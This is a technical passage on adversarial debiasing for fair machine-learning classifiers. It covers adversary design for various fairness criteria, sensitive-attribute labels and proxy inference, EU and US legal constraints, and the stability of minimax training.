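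Whether that is an improvement depends on what a positive prediction brings. If it brings a credit offer, more women now receive one, but the extra errors may hurt those who are offered loans they can't repay. An adversary that enforces equalized odds may help the group with the higher error rate or make the other group worse off, because either change can satisfy the criterion.

Zhang and colleagues note that neither remaining gap is statistically significant (p = 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives). But the test set has only 590 high-earning women, so the data are also compatible with a true gap in false negatives of about 5 points. The result may also be hard to reproduce. When *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* ran adversarial debiasing on the same data, the remaining error-rate gap averaged 14.2 points, with a standard deviation of 8.6, and accuracy was 81.6%.

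### Attaching the adversary to the representation

An adversary on the output constrains only that output, so the representation h can still carry the sensitive attribute as long as the task head doesn't reveal it. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) point out that with their loss, using an optimal adversary that sees only the prediction and the true label is equivalent to adding the fairness gap to the training loss, which simpler penalty methods already do. They attach the adversary to h instead, which gives it more information and extends the guarantee to every classifier that takes h as input.

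Chen and colleagues prove that, for their treatment-assignment rules, if h is independent of the attribute, so is the decision, whatever the output layer does. They also have a practical reason for using the last hidden layer, since it usually contains more numbers than the output. With two possible treatments, their output is a single number, which makes it hard to remove information about the attribute while keeping what the decision needs.

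In one test, Chen and colleagues used a marketing experiment in which 64,000 customers received one of three email strategies. The sensitive attribute was whether a customer had bought women's merchandise in the past year. A similar method without any fairness component assigned strategies very differently to the two groups, with a disparity of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.05, and the estimated share of customers who visited the website barely changed (18.3% against 18.4%). The adversary accounts for only part of the reduction, because the method also penalizes covariance between the output and the attribute, and removing either component increased the disparity.

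For a single model whose task head will never change, removing demographic signal from all of the representation h does more than the fairness criterion requires. The stronger guarantee is mainly useful when someone else will use h.

### A bound on any later classifier

Madras and colleagues describe a data owner who sells representations of people to a vendor, who then builds predictors for purposes the owner doesn't know. The vendor may care only about accuracy, or may want to discriminate. The owner can't supervise the vendor, but can control what the representation contains. In training, the adversary stands in for the vendor who wants to discriminate. If that vendor can't produce a large gap between groups, one who cares only about accuracy can't produce one by accident.

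To make this exact, they replace cross-entropy with a score that measures the gap directly. Let q be the adversary's output, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates whether a is 1. Its score is

1 − (average of |q − a| in group 0) − (average of |q − a| in group 1)

The adversary maximizes this score and the encoder minimizes it. Each group is averaged separately, so a small group counts as much as a large one, which is why Madras and colleagues call the loss group-normalized. If q is always 0 or 1, the score is the share of group 0 that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the share of group 1 that it identifies correctly, minus 1, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification.

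Now take any classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions from h, and suppose it says yes more often to group 0. An adversary can copy it, guessing group 0 for every yes and group 1 for every no. This adversary's score is

P(yes in group 0) + P(no in group 1) − 1 = P(yes in group 0) − P(yes in group 1)

which is exactly the classifier's demographic-parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high as this one, so its score is an upper bound on the gap of every classifier that uses h. Edwards and Storkey's bound rests on the same argument, but in the form illustrated earlier it used plain accuracy and needed groups of equal size. Normalizing by group removes that condition.

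For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label y, and the score is the sum of the same calculation for each label. The best score then limits the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. The copying adversary sometimes has to copy the classifier's prediction for one label and reverse it for the other, so it needs to know y. For equal opportunity, the score includes only one label.

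Madras and colleagues use a small example to show how cross-entropy can fail when groups differ in size. The representation is a single bit, and 95% of people belong to group 0. The bit is 1 for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so if a vendor approves everyone with a 1, the groups' approval rates differ by 37 percentage points. But most people with a 1 still belong to group 0, so even for them an adversary trained with cross-entropy gives group 1 a probability of only about 40%. If its probabilities are turned into guesses, it guesses group 0 for everyone, and the gap goes undetected.

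The bit still improves the cross-entropy adversary's predictions. Its probability for group 1 rises from 3% to 40% when the bit is 1, so its loss is 0.167 instead of 0.199 without the bit, and the encoder still gets a gradient. But that loss can't be read as a fairness guarantee, because the difference of 0.032 is the same amount of mutual information as in the lender's decisions, where the gap was only 25 points.

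Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the group-normalized loss can be difficult to optimize with gradients. On the Adult data, training for a given criterion tended to give the best accuracy when that criterion's gap was small, but the advantage was uneven elsewhere. The bound, like Edwards and Storkey's, assumes an optimal adversary.

### Testing the bound on new tasks

Madras and colleagues tested whether their representations stay fair in tasks the encoder never trained on. They used insurance claims and medical records from more than 60,000 patients, with age (split at 70) as the protected attribute. The original label was whether a patient had a nonzero score on the Charlson index, which estimates the risk of dying within several years. The encoder had to preserve enough information to reconstruct the records, while an equalized-odds adversary tried to predict the age group. They then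 froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers, with no fairness terms, to predict ten other labels, such as whether a patient filed a claim for a particular type of condition.

Madras and colleagues measured unfairness as the sum of the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates. Across the ten tasks, it averaged 0.26 for classifiers trained on the raw records and 0.16 for those trained on the adversarial representation. The adversarial representation gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy than the other representations. They reported an average improvement over the raw records of about 20%, although their task-by-task figures give about 40%.

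For comparison, an adversary attached to the output of the original task left the rest of the representation almost unchanged. The average gap was 0.25, no better than the 0.24 from a representation trained without any fairness measure. New attackers predicted the age group with about 79% accuracy from either representation. On the adversarially cleaned representation, their accuracy was 76%, compared with 74% for always guessing the larger group.

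The gap of 0.16 is still substantial, and on one task it was 0.44. This may be partly because the equalized-odds bound covers only the label the adversary received in training. A representation can be independent of age among patients with the same Charlson result and still differ by age among patients with the same skin condition. The demographic-parity bound uses no label, so it also applies to new tasks.

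### One adversary for each true label

The simplest way to let an adversary use the true label y is to add y to its inputs. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, instead train two adversaries, one on examples with y = 0 and one on examples with y = 1. If neither adversary can tell the groups apart, h has the same distribution in both groups for each true label, and every classifier that predicts y from h satisfies equalized odds. They prove that such a classifier's demographic-parity gap can't exceed the difference in base rates. For the lender, that limit is 30 points, which is also the perfect predictor's gap.

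They also show that equalized odds doesn't make a model equally accurate for both groups. If the two error rates are the same in each group, the difference in overall error is

(difference in base rates) × |false positive rate − false negative rate|

In the test data for Zhang and colleagues' debiased model, 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners. The model misclassifies about 7% of low earners and 44% of high earners, so the formula predicts an accuracy gap of about 7 points between women and men. The model's measured accuracy was 89% for women and 82% for men.

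To close this gap as well, Zhao, Coston and colleagues give the two true labels equal total weight in the task loss. On the Adult data, this brought the difference in overall error close to zero at the highest adversary weight, while the other methods stayed at around 12 points. But only a quarter of people in the data are high earners, and giving them half of the weight caused many more errors overall. The labels are nearly balanced in the COMPAS records, which cover whether criminal defendants reoffend within two years, and the method lost the least accuracy there of the methods they compared.

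Giving the adversary the label y matters most when the label and the attribute are strongly related. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) uses a set of tweets whose training data deliberately links the two. In that data, 80% of the happy tweets are in African American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English, so an encoder that represents sentiment well also reveals the race label. An adversary without y penalizes the encoder for this, even though the encoder has to represent sentiment to predict it. If the adversary already has y, it gains nothing from the sentiment in h and penalizes only what else h reveals about race.

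Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *When Popularity Fails*, make the same argument about recommending films and books. Demographic groups can differ in what they actually like, so removing everything related to the group may also remove the preferences that make recommendations useful. The researchers therefore use a conditional adversary.

Han and colleagues compared several ways of using the label, on the tweets and on biographies labelled with 28 professions. Their own design has one part that all labels share and one part for each label. For each method, they picked the fairest model that lost no more than 5% in accuracy on separate validation data. The fairness score is 100 minus a combined gap in true positive rates across all labels.

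| Adversary | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Without the label | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Label as an extra input | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per label | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared part plus one part per label | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

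Adding the label as a plain input made little difference on the tweets and lowered the fairness score on the biographies. One likely reason is that the adversary has to learn by itself that a feature can indicate one group under one label and the other group under another. Zhang and colleagues built this in by multiplying the prediction by the label, and using a separate adversary for each label also builds it in. Han and colleagues also tried a larger adversary without the label, but it did not match the fairness of their design, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement.

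They conclude that their design clearly beats separate adversaries, but the table supports this only for accuracy on the tweets. On the biographies, separate adversaries were fairer at the same accuracy. Each figure is an average of five runs, and many differences are smaller than the variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that both designs are better than simply appending y.

### Continuous attributes

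Age, income and skin tone vary continuously. Researchers can divide such attributes into bands, as Madras and colleagues did with age, but an adversary that only predicts whether someone is over 70 won't detect differences between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

The adversary can instead predict age in years and minimize the squared error, but this gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a model approves everyone aged 40 and refuses everyone aged 20 or 60, and there are as many people aged 20 as 60. The average age is then 40 among both the approved and the refused. The adversary's best prediction is therefore 40 for everyone, whether or not it has access to the decision, even though the decision depends entirely on age. This can't happen with a two-valued attribute, because the average of a 0-or-1 attribute is the share of people coded 1, which fixes the whole distribution. Grari, El Hajouji and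 colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, show that an adversary of this kind only ensures that the attribute has the same mean at every value of the model's prediction, which generally falls short of demographic parity.

One remedy is to have the adversary predict the attribute's whole distribution. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016), the adversary takes the classifier's output and models the unwanted variable as a mixture of five bell curves. In the age example, it could predict one peak at 40 for approved people and two peaks, at 20 and 60, for refused people, so its loss would reveal the dependence.

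Another remedy is to look for any relationship between h and a using the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation between f(h) and g(a) over all functions f and g. It is zero only if h and a are independent. In the age example, taking g as the distance from 40 gives a perfect correlation with the decision. In *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) use an adversary made of two networks, one for f and one for g, and apply it to the model's prediction. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues apply it to the representation.

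In an artificial test, Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues made one of two input features vary with the sine of the attribute among positive examples. Without debiasing, the network for g learned the sine curve. Debiasing reduced the maximal correlation between the representation and the attribute from 52% to 5%, and reduced accuracy from 79% to 68%.

### Several attributes at once

Protecting two attributes separately doesn't protect their combinations. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from white women, white men, Black women and Black men. It approves 70% of the white women and Black men, but only 30% of the white men and Black women. Its approval rate is 50% for each sex and 50% for each race. Two adversaries, one predicting sex from the decisions and the other race, would do no better than guessing. An adversary that predicts the combination would be right 35% of the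 time, compared with 25% for guessing. Researchers call this problem fairness gerrymandering.

The direct way to handle several sensitive attributes is to treat each combination of their values as a separate group and train the adversary to predict it. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes that parity across all combinations implies parity for each attribute alone. Han and colleagues used this approach in the biographies experiment, with four groups formed from gender and economic status.

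The groups quickly become too small as attributes are combined, an objection that *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) also raises. Ten two-valued attributes make 1,024 groups, and splitting by true label makes the groups smaller still. Han and colleagues' training data contain 221 rappers, of whom about two are women outside the wealthy group, too few for any adversary to learn how that group's representations differ.

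Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, focus on combinations of attributes with enough data. Ignoring the small combinations could leave a gap for women or for a racial minority as a whole, so they add back the groups defined by each single attribute. Training a separate adversary for every group would be slow, so they use one adversary for all groups and prove that its score is an upper bound on the largest gap. They also show that the error in estimating this gap depends heavily on the size of the smallest group but grows very slowly as groups are added. In their tests, the method had its largest advantage over others when there were many attributes and many tiny groups.

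### Matching the input to the goal

The last column gives the lowest cross-entropy loss any adversary could achieve if training reached its goal. H(a given y) is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains when the true label is known.

| Goal | Adversary's input | Best adversary's loss at the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity for one model | Prediction ŷ | H(a) |
| Equalized odds for one model | ŷ and true label y, or one adversary per label | H(a given y) |
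| Equal opportunity for one model | ŷ, from examples with the chosen true label only | H(a) among those examples |
| Demographic parity for any later classifier | Representation h | H(a) |
| Equalized odds for any later classifier of the same label | h and y, or one adversary per label | H(a given y) |
| Any of these for a continuous attribute | As above, with an adversary that predicts the attribute's whole distribution | As above, using the entropy of a continuous variable |
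| Any of these for intersecting attributes | As above, with an adversary that predicts the combination | As above, with a as the combination |

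## Getting sensitive-attribute labels

Engineers need to know the protected attribute of at least some people in the training data to calculate the adversary's loss. They discard the adversary after training, and the finished model usually makes its decisions without the attribute. By contrast, Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds procedure adjusts a finished model's predictions by group, so it needs the attribute of every person the model makes a prediction about.

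### How many labels, and whose

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, tested how few labels the adversary needs. They used gradient reversal to train a network with one hidden layer on the Adult census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The task head learned from all the training data, while the adversary learned from a separate sample of 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 people. Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate, and its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 19.1 points. Its rates of correct predictions for men and women differed by 5.9 points among high earners and 10.8 points among everyone else.

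In most of the set-ups tested, 500 people (1.5% of the training data) were enough to improve fairness noticeably. Samples with equal numbers of men and women narrowed the gaps much more than samples that were two-thirds male like the full data, and the results varied less between runs. The lower variation is the clearer advantage, because the balanced samples also reduced accuracy more at the same λ. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from balancing strengthening the adversary's gradient, which a higher λ would also do.

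Building a balanced sample can require asking many more people than the sample includes. If 5% of people belong to a group, finding 250 of them by random selection means asking roughly 5,000 people. Combinations of attributes are even rarer. Only 1,179 of the 32,561 people in Beutel and colleagues' data are high-earning women, so a random sample of 500 would include about 18.

Beutel and colleagues also varied the incomes of the people in the adversary's training sample. An adversary trained only on high earners most improved equal opportunity among high earners, and one trained only on low earners most improved it among low earners. Training on both groups improved every measure. This fits the theory, because an adversary can only penalise differences among the people in its sample.

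They link a sample with both incomes to demographic parity, but this holds only if each group in the sample keeps its real mix of true labels. The lender from the earlier example approves 56% of group A and 31% of group B. If its engineers trained the adversary on equal numbers of repayers and non-repayers from each group, the lender would approve 50% of the sampled people from A and 45% of those from B, so the 25-point gap would look like 5 points. For demographic parity, it is safer to sample equal numbers from each group, choosing people at random within the group.

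### Separate data for the task and the adversary

Beutel and colleagues' set-up works because the two losses don't have to use the same examples. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, took this further. Their objective is

(task loss over one dataset) − λ × (adversary's loss over another)

The two datasets may overlap or have no examples in common. The first needs only task labels and the second only group labels.

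They tested this by hiding group labels at random in two sets of tweets. One task was to predict sentiment, with the tweet's dialect as the sensitive attribute, and the other was to detect hate speech, with the author's age as the attribute. They compared the trade-off between accuracy and the gap in true positive rates between groups.

| Task | Share of training tweets with group labels | Approximate number | Trade-off compared with using all labels |
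| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 50% | 50,000 | About the same |
| Sentiment | 10% | 10,000 | About the same |
| Sentiment | 1% | 1,000 | Lower accuracy for the same gap |
| Hate speech | 50% | 15,500 | About the same |
| Hate speech | 10% | 3,100 | About the same |
| Hate speech | 0.1% | 31 | Close |

The last row makes the number of labels needed look smaller than it is. Han and colleagues hid labels only in the training data and used the fairness gap on separate validation data to decide which values of λ to examine. The validation sets had about 8,000 tweets for sentiment and 6,700 for hate speech, all with group labels. A company with only 31 labels couldn't choose λ this way. Hiding labels at random also makes the test easier than real use, where the people who volunteer their age or race may differ from those who don't.

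Han and colleagues also trained the adversary for the sentiment task on tweets from the hate speech data, which had labels for whether the author was white. Some of the resulting models halved the fairness gap with little loss of accuracy, but the overall trade-off was worse than with 1,000 labels from the sentiment data itself. In another test, on part-of-speech tagging, the original gap between age groups was only 1.7 points and the test set had 600 sentences, so the small improvements there are weak evidence.

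Other ways of removing an attribute can be more sensitive to missing labels. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) compares two non-adversarial methods on the same kind of sentiment task, with group labels for 5,000 of 100,000 tweets. One method kept nearly all of its task accuracy, while the other left a sentiment classifier whose accuracy was close to chance.

### Estimating the missing labels

Engineers can also train a separate model on the known group labels, use it to estimate the missing ones, and give the adversary both the known and estimated labels. *Say No to the Discrimination* (2020) used this method when predicting the field of work of people on the Slovak social network Pokec, with region as the protected attribute. Most friendships were between people from the same region, so the estimator could use a person's connections to estimate their region. The adversary and a penalty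 on the covariance between predictions and estimated region reduced the gap in positive predictions from 9.1 points to 0.5, while accuracy fell from 70.4% to 70.1%. The gap stayed low with only 200 known labels, whereas without the estimator it was large when labels were scarce.

Estimated labels can work despite their errors. Write â for the estimated attribute. If the errors are unrelated to the representation among people with the same true attribute, then

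gap between estimated groups = true gap × [P(a = 1 given â = 1) − P(a = 1 given â = 0)]

Suppose 80% of the people estimated to be in group A really are in group A, as are 20% of those estimated to be in group B. A true gap of 20 points then measures as 12 (0.6 × 20). The errors shrink the measured gap but don't eliminate it, so an adversary that closes the measured gap also closes the true one. A theorem in *Say No to the Discrimination* is based on this reasoning. Like this example, it assumes that the errors are unrelated to the representation and that the estimates carry some information about the attribute.

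The condition on the errors is harder to meet. The paper argues that it generally holds because the estimator and the main model share no weights. But both models use the same profiles and friendships, so someone with an unusual profile for their region may get both a wrong estimate and an unusual representation, and then the errors are related to h.

Purely random errors do meet the condition. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) flipped people's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%. They trained 14 classifiers on four datasets and measured fairness using the true sex. Most of the fairness methods, including Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing, came close to equalized odds on average at every noise level.

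This evidence is weaker than it seems. At 50% noise the recorded sex is random, so the adversary can't have learned anything about sex from it, yet the models still scored well. Ordinary classifiers were already roughly fair on two of the datasets. The fairness measure also averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

### Labels inferred from names, places and dialect

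Errors in inferred labels usually follow a pattern. In the United States, the standard way to infer race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(race given surname and place) is proportional to P(race given surname) × P(place given race)

Suppose 60% of people with some surname are white and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 10,000 of its Black people. BISG multiplies each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the neighbourhood, which gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 to 1.6. It therefore estimates a 73% chance that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black.

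The formula assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, consider this implausible, partly because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG had an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records but missed 99% of the people whose race was recorded as "Other". *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that BISG can use only location for people with uncommon names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) cites evidence that BISG's error rates vary with demographic and socioeconomic factors.

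Debiasing with an adversary trained on such labels may remove information about the proxy but leave information about the attribute itself. Suppose another lender infers group membership from neighbourhood alone and is correct for 80% of people. The table shows the lender's approvals after debiasing.

| | Really in group A | Really in group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in a mostly-A neighbourhood | 44 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 49 of 100 |
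| Lives in a mostly-B neighbourhood | 15 of 20 | 34 of 80 | 49 of 100 |
| Total | 59 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 98 of 200 |

The approval rate is 49% in both kinds of neighbourhood, so an adversary given only the decisions can't predict the inferred group and provides no signal for further correction. But the lender still favours group A within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 20 points. An audit using the same inferred labels would also find no gap.

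Most of the recent evidence on inferred race comes from measuring disparities, not from training adversaries. Xin and colleagues linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. They found that replacing self-reported race with inferred race could make disparities look smaller or larger, because the errors depended on an area's racial composition and wealth. Misclassification alone pulls the estimates towards those for the majority group, even when most labels are right. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) cites a more reassuring result, that the error in a measured disparity is proportional to the proxy's error, so better proxies help. Companies already use inferred race to measure fairness. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that does this with BISG probabilities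 for six racial and ethnic categories, and acknowledges that errors in those probabilities can carry over into the results.

The "race" labels in Han and colleagues' sentiment data record whether a tweet resembles African American English, not how its author identifies. An adversary trained on these labels works against dialect signal, and the experiment can't measure the effect on Black authors who write in Standard American English. Dialect is sometimes the right target. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that dialect may matter more than race for how well a toxicity classifier works, though a legal audit may need the protected attribute itself.

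Even a modest sample of self-reported labels lets engineers check whether errors in the inferred labels are related to the model's representation or decisions, and measure the true gap after training.

If no group labels are available, developers can train a second network to find examples where the main model makes many errors and give them more weight. This method, adversarially reweighted learning, did about as well on fairness as methods with group labels on three of Ghosh and colleagues' four datasets. But it doesn't try to remove the attribute from h, and the examples it finds may not correspond to any protected group. Mislabelled outliers can also receive too much weight, so Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, spread the weights over similar examples to prevent this. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers still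 need some good demographic data to test such models and monitor them in use.

### European law

The main obstacle to getting sensitive-attribute labels under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is Article 9, which prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Inferring race from surnames is unlikely to avoid the prohibition, because it covers data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin. Sex and age are not on the European Commission's list of special categories, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them.

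Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the possible bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

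Adversarial debiasing is a way of correcting bias, so Article 4a can plausibly cover its training labels. All of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical limits on reuse and strong privacy measures, such as pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
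- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The experiments with small samples matter here because collecting labels for everyone is hard to justify as "strictly necessary" if labels for 10% of people give the same result. Han and colleagues used labels from public data, but the ban on sharing makes it difficult to use another company's labels in the same way. The deletion rule may also leave a company without the labels it needs to check the model again a year later.

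Article 4a doesn't require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Other parts of the Act do require this of providers of high-risk systems, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

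### American law

US rules on collecting these labels vary by sector. Xin and colleagues explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity for credit other than mortgages. For mortgages, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect it. A mortgage lender therefore has race labels to train with, while a car lender usually has to infer them. Regulators have also relied on inferred race, starting with a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, and critics questioned whether it was reliable enough for such cases. Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and guidance from New York's insurance regulator also anticipate the use of inferred labels.

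A company with the right to hold sensitive-attribute labels might not have the right to train with them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race. A lender could argue that adversarial debiasing complies because the finished model never receives anyone's race and gives the same score to applicants with the same inputs. An opponent could reply that the lender chose the model's weights for their effect on racial groups. Ghosh and colleagues call the law the strongest obstacle to using protected attributes, since in some settings including them in a classifier at all would count as direct discrimination. The lender's argument is weakest when the finished model takes the attribute as an input, as in Zhang and colleagues' toy case, where people with the same measurement got different scores depending on their group.

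## Training the two networks together

Adversarial debiasing is harder to train than an ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier is trained on one loss, so an engineer can stop when that loss levels off. With an adversary, a step that lowers one network's loss can raise the other's, and the two losses may never settle. Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings make it diverge quickly.

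### The training loop

A careful run goes through six stages:

1. Train the encoder and task head on the task loss alone until accuracy on separate validation data stops improving. Keep a copy of this model as a baseline.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the adversary on its representations. At this stage it is only a passive probe.
3. For each batch of examples, update the adversary one or more times while the encoder stays fixed. Then keep the adversary fixed and update the encoder and task head once to lower L_task − λ L_adv.
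4. Begin with a small λ and raise it gradually.
5. At regular intervals, measure accuracy, the fairness gap and the overall rate of positive predictions on the validation data. Stop when all three are acceptable or have stopped improving.
6. Repeat the run with several values of λ and several random seeds, which fix the initial weights and the order of the examples. Choose among the saved models using validation data only.

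The two warm-up stages matter because a new adversary has random weights. Its gradient carries no information about the attribute, so an encoder trained on it would change h more or less at random.

In *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026) warm up both networks this way. Their model rates applicants to a computer science department, and the sensitive attributes are low income and first-generation status. Their published algorithm then trains the classifier for many passes through the data without updating the adversary in between. Stage 3 avoids this because an encoder trained against a fixed adversary can push the groups' representations past each other.

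Gradient reversal replaces the two halves of stage 3 with a single backward pass that updates both networks at once. This is convenient and halves the work, but makes training less stable.

### Why training can go in circles

The smallest version of the contest has one weight on each side. Code the two groups as a = 1 and a = −1, and let the encoder produce h = wa, so that w is the strength of the attribute signal. The adversary's probability that a = 1 is σ(uh). It therefore gives everyone's true group a probability of σ(wu), and near zero its loss is about 0.693 − wu/2. The encoder raises this loss by lowering wu, and the adversary lowers it by raising wu. Without the constants, this is the game

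L = wu

in which the encoder changes w to make L smaller and the adversary changes u to make it larger. The equilibrium is w = u = 0, where h carries no signal and the adversary ignores h.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, work out what gradient steps do in this game. If both weights change at once, with step size η, the updates are

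w ← w − ηu
u ← u + ηw

The squares of the new values add up to (1 + η²)(w² + u²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is greater than 1 however small η is. At η = 0.1 the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 100 steps it is 1.64 times its starting value.

Suppose training starts at w = 1 and u = 0, so that h contains the attribute and the adversary has not learned to use it. The adversary raises u, and the encoder responds by lowering w. By step 16, w is almost exactly zero, but u is 1.08, so the encoder's gradient keeps pushing w down. By step 32, w is −1.17. The attribute signal is stronger than at the start, with its sign reversed, and the adversary has to learn the opposite rule. Stopping at step 16 would have left almost no attribute signal in h.

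### Simultaneous or alternating steps

If the encoder's step uses the adversary's new weight instead of its old one, the weights stop spiralling outward. In the same example, these alternating steps keep the weights circling the equilibrium indefinitely, within about 3% of their starting distance from it. Gidel and colleagues show that the average of the weights over an alternating run approaches equilibrium, whereas the average over a simultaneous run diverges. They also analyse extrapolation, which takes a trial step, calculates the gradient there and applies it from the original point. At η = 0.1, this would reduce the distance from equilibrium to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps.

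Real representations also vary within each group, which limits how large a weight the adversary can usefully put on h. A simple way to include this is to change the game to

L = wu − (c/2)u²

where c measures how sharply large values of u hurt the adversary. The table shows the distance from equilibrium after 100 steps at η = 0.1, starting from 1.

| c | Simultaneous steps | Alternating steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
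| 0 | 1.64 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

In this game, simultaneous steps converge only if η is smaller than c, while alternating steps converge in both rows where c is positive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, prove a more general result for games in which both sides have curvature. Near equilibrium, the number of alternating steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, roughly the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, while the number of simultaneous steps grows with the square of the condition number. They also found that alternating updates made generative adversarial networks train much faster.

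The same game shows why it can help to take several adversary steps per encoder step. With enough of them, u reaches its best value, w/c, before the encoder changes. The encoder's gradient is then w/c, so its update always pushes w back toward zero and w does not circle. At c = 0.2, each encoder step halves w.

But a very strong adversary needs a smaller encoder step. At c = 0.05, its best reply to w = 1 is u = 20, so an encoder step of 0.1 moves w to −1, and the next step moves it back to 1. Extra adversary steps also take computing time, and according to Fairlearn, an adversary trained too well compared with the main model can leave almost no gradient. One adversary step per encoder step is a reasonable start, with more if the adversary falls behind.

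### What theory covers for real networks

A real system has thousands or millions of weights, but close to an equilibrium its behaviour breaks down into simple motions, each of which shrinks at some rate s and rotates at some rate b. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, use this to analyse gradient reversal as a game between the encoder, the task head and the adversary. They show that ordinary gradient steps settle only if the learning rate is below a ceiling. For a motion that rotates faster than it shrinks, the ceiling is about

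2s / (b² − s²)

Fast rotation therefore forces very small steps. In their example, s is 3 and b is about 99, which gives a ceiling of about 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, ten times what its formula gives.)

Their remedy is to follow the underlying path more accurately with Runge–Kutta steps, a standard method for solving differential equations. The simplest version calculates the gradient at the current weights and again one step ahead, then moves by the average of the two. In the game L = wu, 100 such steps at η = 0.1 increase the distance by about 0.1% rather than 64%.

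Acuna and colleagues tested this by adapting image classifiers from synthetic pictures to photographs. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 71.7% to 73.8% with the original gradient-reversal method. With a newer adversarial method it rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, in about a third of the training steps, though each step took up to twice as long. These tests measured domain adaptation, so they don't show how much the steps would improve fairness. The theory also assumes that training starts near an equilibrium, which Acuna and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check. Extrapolation did badly in their experiments because it could not train at learning rates above 0.006.

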